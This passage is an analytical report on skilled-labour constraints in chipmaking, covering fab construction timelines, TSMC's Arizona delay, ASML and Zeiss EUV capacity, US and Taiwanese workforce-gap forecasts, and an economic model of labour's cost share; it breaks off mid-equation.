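A shortage of skilled builders and installers can delay a fab by months, but the best-documented shortage didn't last long. TSMC's first fab in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, about a year and a half after the company blamed a delay on a lack of specialised workers. EUV scanners look like a harder limit. ASML expects to make fewer scanners than its customers want in both 2027 and 2028, and a shortage of skilled workers may also contribute to that shortfall, because learning to make the optics takes years.

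### From an empty site to full output

A new fab goes through six phases, which overlap because crews can install machines in one part of the cleanroom while other crews are still finishing another part.

| Phase | What happens | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | The company chooses a site, designs the fab and gets approval for the building, its emissions and its water use | Design engineers, environmental specialists, officials |
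| Shell | Crews pour the foundations and put up the frame and roof | Masons, carpenters, steelworkers |
| Cleanroom | Crews fit air filters, power lines, and pipes for pure water, gases and chemicals | Pipefitters, welders, electricians |
| Tool installation | Crews move the machines in, connect them and calibrate them | Specialised pipefitters and electricians, toolmakers' field engineers |
| Qualification | Engineers run test wafers until the machines and the process meet their targets | Process and equipment engineers |
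| Ramp | The fab starts more wafers each month while engineers raise the yield | Engineers and technicians |

McKinsey estimates that an American fab takes two to three years to build, plus a year or more to install the machines and ramp up. Installing the machines requires the rarest construction skills. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 2,000 machines and an average of 50 pipes and cables per machine, or about 100,000 connections. A pipefitter who has only worked on office buildings can't simply take over this work, because one dirty weld can contaminate the gas that reaches every wafer.

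Building times differ a lot between countries, and sources measure them differently. TrendForce reports averages from a study of 635 fabs by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which counted the days from groundbreaking to production. Exyte, a German company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, counts from the start of permitting and design to the handover of the building. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by Exyte, gives the company's figure for Taiwan, and *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, from Tom's Hardware, gives its figure for the United States.

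| Place | Groundbreaking to production, 1990–2020 (CSET) | Permits and design to handover (Exyte) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (22 months) | 19 months |
| World | 682 days (22 months) | – |
| United States | 736 days (24 months) | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) | – |

An American fab takes 13 per cent longer to build than a Taiwanese one according to CSET, and twice as long according to Exyte. The figures differ partly because CSET measures from groundbreaking, when the company already has its main permits. CSET's average also includes many older and smaller fabs.

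Exyte blames the American delays on permits and on crews not building around the clock. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* also recommends that American governments speed up approvals. Slow permits aren't caused by a shortage of builders, but the lack of night shifts may be partly, because a site running three shifts needs up to three times as many people as one running a single shift. Cheap labour doesn't guarantee fast construction, though. Southeast Asia has the longest average construction time in the table, although construction wages in most of the region are far below American ones.

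### How many builders a fab needs

Semiconductor Digest estimates that building such a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 2,000 hours per person per year, a two-year project would need an average of 7,500 to 10,000 people. That is nearly four times the 2,050 to 2,550 engineers and technicians that a leading-edge fab employs, according to McKinsey.

McKinsey's own estimate of the building crew is much lower, at about 100 construction workers for every $1 billion spent, or 2,000 for a $20 billion fab. The larger figure fits TSMC's Arizona site better. TSMC said in mid-2023 that about 12,000 people were working there each day, when it planned to spend $40 billion on two fabs. McKinsey's ratio would give 4,000, but it may leave out some of the subcontractors' crews.

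Most of these workers have skills that other industries want too. McKinsey points to $550 billion of American public infrastructure spending that draws on the same pipefitters and carpenters. AI data centres also need many electricians and pipefitters, so data centre projects compete with fab projects for workers.

### TSMC's delay in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024, with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Construction began in 2021, and the first machines arrived in December 2022. That month TSMC also announced a second fab, where it planned to start production in 2026.

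In July 2023 TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told investors that production at the first fab would slip to 2025 because too few workers had the skills to install equipment in a chip plant. He said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan for a limited time to train local workers. The unions put the number of technicians at about 500.

The unions rejected this explanation. Aaron Butler, who led the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, accused TSMC of blaming American workers as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign ones. A pipefitters' union asked members of Congress to block the visas. Workers also complained about safety and poor organisation at the site. In December 2023 TSMC and the council reached an agreement on training, safety and local hiring that still allowed TSMC to bring in foreign specialists.

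Both sides had an interest in how the delay was explained, since TSMC wanted visas and was negotiating for American subsidies, while the unions wanted the jobs. Outsiders can't tell how many months of the delay came from missing skills and how many from poor planning, permits or design changes. In a speech in January 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave several causes for the delay. He said that getting permits had taken at least twice as long as in Taiwan, that the company had spent $35 million working out rules for the project with local authorities, and that it had brought about half of its construction workers from Texas.

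TSMC moved engineers as well as installers to Arizona. By the summer of 2024 the site had about 2,200 employees, roughly half of whom had come from Taiwan, according to the *New York Times*. TSMC had also sent hundreds of its American recruits to train at its fabs in Tainan, many for a year or more.

The first fab entered volume production in the last quarter of 2024. Wei said its yield was comparable to those of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. A few months earlier, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, had reportedly told a webinar that it was about four percentage points higher. This is good evidence that a fab in a new country can match the old ones, but weaker evidence of how quickly new staff learn. The fab uses a version of the 5 nm process that TSMC had been running in Taiwan for years, so its engineers were copying solutions instead of looking for them, and half of them had experience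 from Taiwan.

### How long the shortage lasted

TrendForce put the delay at a year, but it was probably shorter, because production began in the last quarter of 2024, just within the period TSMC had first promised. The fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production. TSMC's first fab in Japan took about two years and eight months with crews working around the clock, though it makes older and simpler chips.

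The second Arizona fab has gone better. According to 张's transcript of the October 2026 call, the building is finished, crews are installing the machines, and production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. However, TSMC had already moved the start date in January 2024 from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and Liu linked the timing partly to how much the American government would pay. Being ahead of the revised schedule suggests that crews who had learned on the first fab were not holding up the second, though it doesn't rule out earlier delays from labour problems.

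The delay also had little effect on world supply. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month would lose 240,000 wafers if it opened a year late, about 7 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of world output at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025. The true loss was smaller, because a new fab makes few wafers in its first year.

Arizona had too few people who knew how to install chipmaking machines, but TSMC could fly them in from Taiwan, which had enough. This doesn't increase the number of installers worldwide, so if TSMC is building 13 plants in Taiwan at the same time as five or six abroad, the installers it sends overseas won't be available at home. A shortage at every site at once would last as long as it takes to train more installers, and we can't infer much from Arizona about how bad it would be.

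### Managers for plants abroad

TSMC's leaders now worry about managers too. Y.J. Mii, the company's co-chief operating officer, discussed the problem at a forum in September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

TSMC has few experienced managers outside Taiwan. SemiAnalysis found that 87 per cent of TSMC's employees worked in Taiwan and 88 per cent of its managers were Taiwanese. Yet about 30 per cent of the plants it plans to build over the next few years are overseas. People who lead a production ramp have usually spent years working on earlier ones, so TSMC can't train them in a few months. It also needs its existing ramp leaders for new fabs in Taiwan.

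TSMC could face the same problem at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk wants to build in Texas. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity there, but that TSMC would have to run the plant. Such a deal could save TSMC some construction work, but the company would still have to find the managers and engineers.

So far there is no public sign that a lack of managers has delayed a plant. The visible effect of building abroad is higher costs. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by almost 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the following years, as more American fabs ramp up. Staff costs account for only part of that reduction.

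### How many EUV scanners ASML can make

A finished cleanroom can't produce chips until its machines arrive. ASML's advanced machines take more than a year to arrive after they are ordered, according to Jacob (2026) in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. Nearly all the EUV scanners ASML sells are low-NA machines, the standard type. High-NA machines print finer patterns and cost about $400 million each, and few fabs use them yet. The figure for 2025 comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and the others follow from the plans ASML (2026) published in July.

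| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | – |
| 2026 | about 65 | 48% |
| 2027 | about 85 (planned) | about 30% |
| 2028 | about 110 (under study) | about 30% |

These numbers understate the growth in what fabs can print, because newer scanners are faster. In July ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that 30 per cent more machines in 2027 would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines (Statementdog transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). ASML also sells upgrades, many of them software, that speed up scanners already in use.

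Even so, by October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was telling investors that supply would miss demand in 2027 and 2028, and the company was trying to deliver perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). In April he had promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means".

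ASML's cleanrooms are one limit. The company is building a new campus in Eindhoven, but the first phase will not open until 2029, so for now growth has to come from the space it has. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* explains how. ASML wants to cut the time a scanner spends in the cleanroom from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, mainly by testing less, and to give space now used for research to production. If every assembly place is always occupied, then

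scanners per year = assembly places × 52 ÷ weeks per scanner

The shorter time raises output per place by 38 to 47 per cent. That would cover the growth planned for 2027, but going from 65 scanners to 110 requires a 69 per cent increase, so the rest would have to come from the research space or other improvements. Some of the gain may also already be included in the 2026 figure.

A general shortage of staff doesn't seem to be holding ASML back. It raised output by almost half in one year, and in January 2026 it announced plans to cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly managers in its technology and IT departments. It does need more people in some roles. Fouquet said in July that ASML was expanding its teams, and he partly credited the higher output to the crews who install machines at customers' fabs (ASML (2026)). Installing a high-NA scanner reportedly takes about 250 engineers six months.

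### The optics from Oberkochen

Every EUV scanner contains mirrors from Zeiss SMT, a German company and the only maker of these optics. ASML said in its annual report for 2025 that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can make, according to James (2026) in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. In October 2026, though, Fouquet said that Zeiss was not the limiting factor.

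Both statements may have been true when ASML made them. Zeiss may have caught up since, or ASML's own assembly may have come to limit output more as its targets rose. Fouquet also had an interest in calming investors, whereas ASML has to warn them of risks in its annual report.

Zeiss can't quickly make more optics when ASML wants them. iXBT's *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (2026) reports that a single mirror takes several months to make. Specialists then measure it to a fraction of a nanometre in vacuum chambers that weigh more than 150 tonnes. The optics of one high-NA scanner have more than 40,000 parts, and its lighting system has another 25,000.

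New buildings take longer still. Zeiss broke ground in May 2022 on an expansion in Oberkochen that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. The first new building, an office building, opened in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). Zeiss is also adding a factory in Wetzlar and more cleanroom space in Rossdorf. ASML helps pay for the growth. By the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion and prepaid another €1.19 billion for optics.

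Zeiss then has to staff the new space. Dir.bg's *Zeiss разширява ключов завод в Германия* says that its specialists take considerable time to train but gives no figure. The closest public comparison is the German apprenticeship for precision opticians, which lasts three and a half years. No comparable figure exists for the people who assemble scanners at ASML, though the jump in output in 2026 suggests that they take less time to train than opticians, or that ASML needs fewer extra hours per machine.

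Training time limits growth because experienced workers have to teach the new ones. If each of them trains k newcomers at a time and the training lasts T years, the skilled workforce can grow each year by a factor of

(1 + k)^(1/T)

If each expert trains one person at a time, a workforce can double every year when the skill takes one year to learn. When the skill takes three and a half years, the workforce can grow by only 22 per cent a year, below the 30 per cent by which ASML wants to raise scanner output. To keep up, Zeiss would need three trainees for every two experts, or would have to produce more optics per hour of work. It can do some of both. Apprentices do useful work long before they finish training, and machines do much of the polishing, so output can grow faster than this calculation implies. But the calculation also ignores people who leave, which makes its growth rates too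 high.

### How a missing worker becomes a missing machine

Suppose that ASML plans to build 85 scanners in a year but ships 80 because Zeiss, short of trained people, delivers only 80 sets of optics. A current model can expose 230 wafers an hour. If it runs 70 per cent of the time and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, it can serve about 5,900 wafers a month. Without the other five scanners, chipmakers would lose capacity for about 29,000 wafers a month, more than TSMC first planned for its whole Arizona fab. TSMC would see only a late delivery, so it would truthfully tell its investors that equipment was scarce and would not mention the labour shortage at Zeiss.

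Machines can also be late for reasons other than a shortage of workers. In 2025 ASML expected to sell far fewer immersion scanners (an older type that fabs use alongside EUV) than customers turned out to want, and it told Zeiss to prepare for the lower number. As a result, output was weak in early 2026. ASML remains careful, demanding down payments large enough "to hurt" a customer who cancels and putting off taking orders for 2029 and 2030.

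Long training makes such misjudgements harder to correct. A company that underestimates demand can order more parts within months, but it can't quickly make up for the apprentices it didn't hire. A precision optician who started training in autumn 2026 would qualify in 2030, after the two years in which ASML expects to fall short.

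## How large is the shortage of skilled chip workers?

The US chip industry will be short 127,000 to 157,000 workers by 2030, according to the largest current forecast. Forecasts like this subtract projected new workers from projected new jobs. Nobody has counted that many vacancies, and American chip employment has fallen since 2023. The evidence from Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, is more direct. Employers there have more than two openings per job seeker, and up to twelve per job seeker in factory construction.

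### The main estimates

The latest American study comes from McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and the National Network for Microelectronics Education (NNME). SEMI is a trade association of chipmakers and their suppliers, and its foundation runs the NNME, a training network funded by the American government. According to Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, the study estimates that the industry will need 189,000 additional full-time workers from 2026 to 2030: 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. It projects that only 62,000 will be available, a gap of 127,000.

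The upper figure of 157,000 probably excludes training programmes funded by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Quinn reports that these programmes should add about 31,000 workers, and without them the gap would be about 158,000.

Two older American estimates are still cited. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023), produced with Oxford Economics, estimated a gap of 67,000 workers. *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* (Wiseman, Jay and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier McKinsey estimate of 59,000 to 146,000.

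SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy Publishes 2025 Skills Strategy Report* (2025) puts Europe's shortfall at about 10,800 skilled workers a year. Nearly 30 per cent of the workforce will retire by 2030, while the number of graduates in relevant fields grows by less than 1 per cent a year. Europe makes few AI chips, but the shortfall could affect its production of EUV scanners and their optics.

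SEMI also estimates that the industry will need one million extra skilled workers worldwide by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*.

| Published | Area and period | Workers needed | Projected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States, 2023–2030 | 238,000 | 67,000 |
| 2024 | United States, 2024–2029 | 164,000 | 59,000–146,000 |
| 2026 | United States, 2026–2030 | 189,000 | 127,000–157,000 |
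| 2025 | Europe | – | 10,800 a year |
| 2025 | World, to 2030 | 1 million | – |

Tom's Hardware describes the global figure of a million first as people the industry needs to hire and then as a possible shortfall, so it has no gap beside it. The same article gives regional shortfalls of 67,000 for the United States, over 100,000 for Europe and over 200,000 for Asia-Pacific. These add up to little more than a third of a million, so the million makes more sense as a number of hires. Even the European shortfall looks high, since 10,800 a year adds up to only 54,000 in five years.

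McKinsey's upper estimate of the American shortage rose by only 11,000 between 2024 and 2026, while its lower estimate more than doubled. The lower estimate in 2024 assumed that training programmes would meet all their targets, which would have cut the shortage by 87,000 and produced more technicians than the industry needed. In 2026 the two estimates were only 30,000 apart. McKinsey seems to have become much less hopeful about the programmes and only somewhat more worried about everything else.

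### How McKinsey calculates a gap

Wiseman and colleagues explain the method of 2024, and the 2026 study probably uses a similar one:

gap = (new capacity × workers per unit of capacity + replacements for leavers) − (graduates × share who join the industry)

The estimate starts with announced fabs, which would add 2.9 million wafers of yearly capacity between 2020 and 2029. At past ratios of staff to capacity, they would create 107,000 jobs. Replacing people who leave raises the number of jobs to fill to about 190,000, of which 164,000 fall in 2024 or later. For the supply of workers, the estimate assumes that the number of graduates will grow by 2 per cent a year, that 52 per cent of engineering graduates will take engineering jobs, and that 3 per cent of those will choose the chip industry. On that basis, only about 1,500 engineers join the industry each year, along with about 1,000 technicians.

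The forecast is rough, because it can change by a factor of four or more depending on the staffing ratio used. A need for 107,000 people to make 2.9 million wafers a year works out at 27 wafers per worker. McKinsey's figures for a single leading-edge fab imply 117 to 212 wafers per engineer or technician, so the same capacity would need only 14,000 to 25,000 of them. The two ratios aren't fully comparable, because the lower one draws on headcounts from different companies and phases of construction, and may include researchers, installers and the staff of small, old fabs.

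Workers who leave their jobs account for 83,000 of the 190,000. An engineer who moves from Intel to Micron creates one vacancy and fills another. If the calculation includes such moves in the attrition rate but counts only graduates as replacements, it overstates the industry-wide shortage.

### Where the figure of 67,000 came from

The Semiconductor Industry Association worked in the opposite direction, from the whole economy down to the chip industry. It expected 238,000 chip industry openings for technicians, engineers and computer scientists by 2030, of which 153,000 were to replace people leaving their jobs. Oxford Economics then calculated that graduates across the American economy fell short of openings by 20 per cent for technicians and 39 per cent for both engineers and computer scientists. Applying those rates to the chip industry's openings gave an estimated shortfall of 67,000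 workers, without measuring any shortage at chip companies themselves.

The association also said that 58 per cent of the industry's new jobs risked going unfilled. That figure is the gap across all openings divided by only the 115,000 new jobs. The gap is 28 per cent of all 238,000 technical openings.

American colleges produced about 133,000 graduates a year in the relevant fields, or about 109,000 after subtracting foreign students who leave the country. Employers had about 67,000 openings a year that called for such a degree, so there were 1.6 graduates for every opening. The calculation still produces a shortage of engineers because it counts only the 38 per cent of graduates who go on to work as engineers. If 62 per cent did, the shortage would disappear.

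So the shortage of engineers that the association described was largely a shortage of people who wanted to work as engineers at the pay and conditions on offer. Another weakness is that *Chipping Away* assumes every opening needs one new graduate. It calls this assumption "clearly" imperfect in its appendix, since a technician may start as an apprentice straight from high school.

### What the forecasts leave out

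Employers who can't find staff can raise pay, and it seems this could attract more people to the chip industry. Eastland and Smillie, in *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival*, report that only about 3 per cent of American engineering students go into the industry, because most prefer better-paid software work.

They can also retrain people from other industries. The 2026 study projects that Arizona will lack about 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians by 2030. According to Quinn, it also finds that the state could close these gaps by retraining about 5 per cent of the engineers and 2 per cent of the technicians in related industries, such as aerospace and electronics. That implies a pool of roughly 120,000 engineers and 210,000 technicians. Other employers also want these workers, but the shortage looks much less alarming than the national total suggests.

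Migration could greatly affect the shortage of workers with advanced degrees. Karsten and Koslosky report that international students earned six in ten advanced degrees in chip-related engineering and computer science in 2024. The 2026 study projects that 35 to 40 per cent of master's and doctoral graduates will leave the country. At a 2025 workshop held by Karsten and Koslosky's centre, participants worried less about technicians than about immigration rules that keep out people with advanced degrees.

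Finally, announced factories may open late or not at all. The 2026 study counts more than $390 billion of announced investment, including long-delayed projects such as Intel's in Ohio.

Together, such changes could more than halve the gap. If delays push a fifth of the 189,000 jobs beyond 2030, automation cuts the remaining need by 10 per cent, and 20,000 people move in from other industries, the need falls to 136,000 and the supply rises to 82,000. The gap is then 54,000 instead of 127,000. These assumptions are uncertain but not extreme.

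But if every chip company raises pay at once, most of the extra money will at first go to people who already work in the industry, because new workers take time to train. According to Wiseman and colleagues, technician programmes take two weeks to 18 months, while engineering programmes take four to five years. New engineers then need experience on the job. Higher pay could therefore end a shortage of technicians fairly soon and still leave too few process engineers as chip production ramps up in the late 2020s.

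The forecasts also depend on a condition that headlines tend to omit. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* (2026), an opinion piece praising the 2026 study, says the gap will open "if current talent production remains unchanged". Read that way, the number is an estimate of how much training, pay or immigration would have to change to prevent the gap, and it can be useful even if the gap never opens.

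### Who benefits from a large number

The publishers of these estimates have a stake in the answer. *The National Network for Microelectronics Education* (SEMI, 2025) announced an initial federal award of $40 million to SEMI's foundation for the training network. When SEMI (2026) launched the network's first four regional centres, it gave the gap of 127,000 to 157,000 as the reason for the network. Eastland and Smillie report that the study recommends continued government funding. The Semiconductor Industry Association used its figure to ask for training money and easier visas for foreign graduates.

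This means the publishers had little reason to look for assumptions that would shrink the gap. Their numbers could still be right, and someone who expects a shortage would sensibly ask for the same things. Karsten and Koslosky note that industry advocates were already telling Congress about the same shortages, and asking for the same visa reforms, in 1999.

### What has happened since 2023

Employment so far doesn't fit the forecasts well. AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), a staffing company's summary of official data, reports that employment in the manufacture of chips and other electronic components fell 8 per cent, from about 401,000 in early 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association had expected growth of 4.2 per cent a year, or about 13 per cent over the same period. It thought even its low case, growth of 2.1 per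 cent a year, was unlikely.

The comparison is imperfect because the official series includes makers of circuit boards and other components but leaves out companies that only design chips, while the association counted designers and toolmakers. Some of the fall may therefore have happened outside chipmaking.

Falling employment doesn't rule out a shortage either, since a company that can't replace the people who leave also shrinks. But some of the fall was deliberate. Intel announced about 15,000 job cuts worldwide in August 2024 and further cuts in 2025. Karsten and Koslosky report that more than 900 people in Arizona completed a ten-day technician course set up with Intel and TSMC, but many of those surveyed were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. The 2026 study finds that 70 to 90 per cent of trainees get jobs when a course is tied to actual hiring, but if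 technicians were in very short supply, trainees should find work without that link.

Engineers seem harder to find than technicians or computer scientists. In the 2026 study's survey, 73 per cent of employers reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, against 48 per cent for technicians and 33 per cent for computer scientists. These answers don't show how many jobs stay empty or for how long. Figures from 2022 are more useful. That year, 5 per cent of engineering posts were unfilled, and American chip manufacturing was short of about 13,000 people, including 7,000 engineers. That shortage was real, but only a tenth of the lowest gap in the 2026 study.

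AMTEC puts average pay in chipmaking proper at $57.78 an hour in February 2026, about 55 per cent above the average for private employers. This doesn't establish how large the shortage is, because high pay may reflect skill, and the figure doesn't show whether chip wages are rising faster than others.

AMTEC's data also give a reason to doubt that staffing ratios are fixed. Sales per employee at American chip companies rose from about $283,000 in 2001 to $744,000 in 2024. Inflation and a shift towards more valuable chips explain part of the rise, but companies have clearly learned to sell much more without hiring proportionally more workers.

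The 2026 study forecasts that demand for workers will accelerate after 2027, when several new fabs increase production at once. TechEd Magazine reports that, according to the study, shortages could delay fab start-ups and slow the growth in production. The best-documented delay so far, at TSMC's first Arizona fab, involved a shortage of people skilled in installing machines, whereas most of the forecasts concern engineers and technicians who would work in a finished fab.

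The American totals are also the wrong measure of the shortage for AI chips, because they cover fabs that make memory and chips for cars, weapons and household goods as well as AI processors. Making the leading-edge wafers for the main AI chips of 2025 took only a few thousand fab workers, most of them in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's shortage

Taiwanese executives have long complained of "five shortages": water, power, labour, land and talent. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said at a ceremony for a new science park in southern Taiwan that "what we still lack most is talent" and called for more training, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026).

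This seems to conflict with TSMC's investor calls in April and July, when neither Wei nor his finance chief named workers as a limit on output. The audiences explain some of the difference. Investors want to know about capacity, while Taiwan's president, who was at the ceremony, can change training and immigration policy. The president spoke after Wei and described plans to make work permits easier to get. Wei was also comparing talent with four other things TSMC needs from Taiwan. His list did not include EUV scanners or cleanrooms, so talent could be the scarcest of the five without limiting wafer output.

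TSMC plans to hire 8,000 people in Taiwan in 2026, equal to about 9 per cent of its worldwide staff before subtracting leavers. One analyst estimates that its capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm is growing by about 25 per cent a year, so the company evidently doesn't expect to need staff to grow as fast as leading-edge wafer output. *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that new engineers with a master's degree would earn an average of NT$2.2 million (about $69,000) a year.

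The best figures for the wider industry come from 104 Job Bank, an online job platform. Chip companies posted an average of 47,000 openings a month in 2026, over 20 per cent more than a year earlier (Focus Taiwan, *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search*, 2026). UDN reports that there were more than two openings per job seeker in the industry, and as many as twelve in factory construction.

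These figures also have weaknesses, because a post that stays empty for six months may appear in six monthly counts, and people who change jobs through friends or recruiters may never register as job seekers. But the figures are based on actual vacancies, unlike the American forecasts. The especially high number in factory construction is also consistent with an industry that is speeding up its expansion.

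Smaller companies seem to have the most trouble hiring. UDN quotes the general manager of a chip materials supplier who asked his university classmates for recruits. One told him that the big companies had already hired every engineer. Some equipment suppliers were offering NT$100,000 a month, before bonuses, to engineers with only two years' experience. The chairman of Auras, which makes cooling systems, was less worried and said people could still be found "if the price is right".

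He may be right about any one company. But TSMC can usually hire the engineers it competes for, so it may have few vacancies and still receive parts and materials late because its suppliers lost staff.

Taiwan's falling number of births makes the shortage harder to fix. About 248,000 children were born there in 2002 and about 204,000 in 2006, so the number of people turning 24, a common age for finishing a master's degree, will fall by roughly 17 per cent between 2026 and 2030. The comparable fall in South Korea is about 9 per cent. Chip companies can hire a larger share of each graduating class, which their pay already helps them do, but that leaves fewer engineers for other employers. Otherwise they will have to recruit more people from abroad or use less labour to make each wafer.

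## Does labour's small share of the cost show that it is not the limit?

Labour could be the limit even if it is a small share of the cost. When workers are scarce, their pay rises, but their share of the cost can stay the same. At TSMC, pay per employee has roughly doubled since 2018, while total pay has remained about 10 per cent of revenue. Much of that rise came from bonuses that depend on profit, so it is weak evidence of a shortage. A fab's wage bill also leaves out the people who make its machines. A small group of them could limit output even if their pay were only 1 per cent of the cost of a chip.

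### A dispute over fab costs

The question came up in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. In April 2022 Ege Erdil posted an essay there, *Hyperbolic takeoff*, about how fast the world might change once AI can replace human workers. Erdil wrote that if computing power holds AI back, this is mostly because making chips is "bottlenecked by the human involvement that's required along the supply chain".

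One reader asked for evidence, arguing that labour is only 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of a modern fab, which makes it worth saving on but not a key bottleneck. A reply called this figure "highly misleading" because in a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, labour's share of the cost is the same whether workers are plentiful or scarce. The reader accepted the point.

The reply answers the objection well, but it is not evidence that labour is scarce. To find out whether it is, we need to know whether the cost figure is right, how well the model fits chipmaking and what has happened to chip workers' pay.

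### What share of the cost is labour?

The reader linked to McKinsey's *Reducing indirect labor costs at semiconductor companies*, which puts indirect labour at about 18 to 20 per cent of a fab's yearly manufacturing expenses. Indirect labour includes technicians, engineers and office staff but not the operators who process the wafers. The article's text mentions 20 to 30 per cent only as the amount by which some companies had cut their indirect labour costs. The reader may have added an allowance for operators or confused the two figures.

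The range is still about right for the company that makes most AI processors. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* put pay and benefits at NT$396 billion in 2025 (about $12.7 billion) and NT$302 billion in 2024. How large a share that is depends on what we compare it with:

| Pay and benefits as a share of | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Production costs (production staff only) | 12.9% | 15.4% |
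| All operating costs, including research and sales | 19% | 21% |
| Labour and capital costs, with a 10% return on capital | 23% | 27% |

The last row suits the Cobb-Douglas model best because it leaves out materials, and the model has only two inputs, labour and capital. In that row, the cost of capital is depreciation plus an assumed normal return of 10 per cent on the book value of TSMC's plant. Any profit above that comes from TSMC's strong market position and isn't a cost of production. A higher assumed return would make labour's share smaller, but 25 per cent is a reasonable starting point.

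### Why the share can stay fixed

The Cobb-Douglas function for a labour share of 25 per cent is

Y = L^0.25 × K^0.75

Here Y is output, L is labour and K is capital (machines and buildings). If both inputs double, output doubles. If only one grows, each addition raises output by less than the one before.

A company that competes for workers hires until one more worker costs as much as that worker adds to the value of output. In this function, one more worker adds 0.25 × Y ÷ L, so that is the wage. Total pay is the wage times L, or 0.25 × Y, so labour receives a quarter of the value of output at any level of L and K.

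Suppose a fab produces 100 units of output and pays its workers 25. If its capital grows tenfold and its workforce stays the same, output rises to 562, because 10^0.75 is 5.62. The workers receive 141, still a quarter, so each earns 5.6 times as much as before. To reach 1,000 units with the same workers, the fab would need 21.5 times its original capital. The lack of workers holds output back even though labour's share has not changed.

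Labour's small share of the cost does make it less important at the margin. In this model, 10 per cent more workers raise output by 2.4 per cent, while 10 per cent more capital raises it by 7.4 per cent. But if a company can easily buy 50 per cent more machines and can hardly hire anyone, the shortage of workers will still slow its growth.

Labour in this model slows growth but does not stop it. More of either input always raises output, so labour is also not a binding constraint in the strict sense.

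### A ceiling that doesn't apply to chipmakers

The reply on LessWrong went further and argued that a fixed workforce puts a ceiling on output. This follows if capital wears out and producers can replace it only from their own output. Suppose that they reinvest a share s of output and that a share d of the capital wears out each year. Capital stops growing when new investment only just replaces what wears out:

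s × Y = d × K

Combining this with the production function gives

Y = (s ÷ d)³ × L

If producers reinvest 40 per cent of output and 20 per cent of capital wears out each year, output levels off at 8 units per worker. Reinvesting 60 per cent raises that level to 27 units. In either case, once output has levelled off, it can grow further only if the workforce grows.

Such a ceiling would take so long to matter that it could be left out of a forecast to 2030. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks each year by about a quarter of the depreciation rate, d. TSMC writes off roughly a fifth of its plant each year, so the gap would shrink by about 5 per cent a year and take about 14 years to halve.

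The ceiling also describes a whole economy better than it describes one industry. Chipmakers buy capital from the rest of the economy rather than making it from their own output, and investors or customers can pay for it. TSMC spent NT$1,272 billion (about $41 billion) on plant and equipment in 2025, well under 0.1 per cent of world output. Erdil recognises in his essay that buying pushes up prices only when it becomes large enough. He thought the world couldn't devote much more than 10 to 20 per cent of its output to improving AI, because input prices would rise.

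If chipmakers can buy as much capital as they like at a constant price, they keep adding machines until another one no longer pays for itself. With the workforce fixed, output then depends on the price of chips:

Y is proportional to L × (price of chips ÷ price of capital)³

Each 1 per cent rise in the chip price therefore raises output by about 3 per cent. A 10 per cent rise raises output by 33 per cent and pay per worker by 46 per cent. Chipmakers could respond strongly to higher demand without adding workers.

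This is a strong argument against Erdil's claim if the only scarce people are those in the fabs. Its weak point is the assumption that the price of capital stays constant. TSMC is already paying more for its tools, and it can't get an EUV scanner that ASML has no capacity to build by offering more money.

### When machines can't easily replace people

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that capital can replace labour fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily, is exactly 1 in this function. When the elasticity is near 0, an extra machine adds almost nothing without workers to run it. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole. No comparable estimate exists for leading-edge fabs.

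With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting share, the production function becomes

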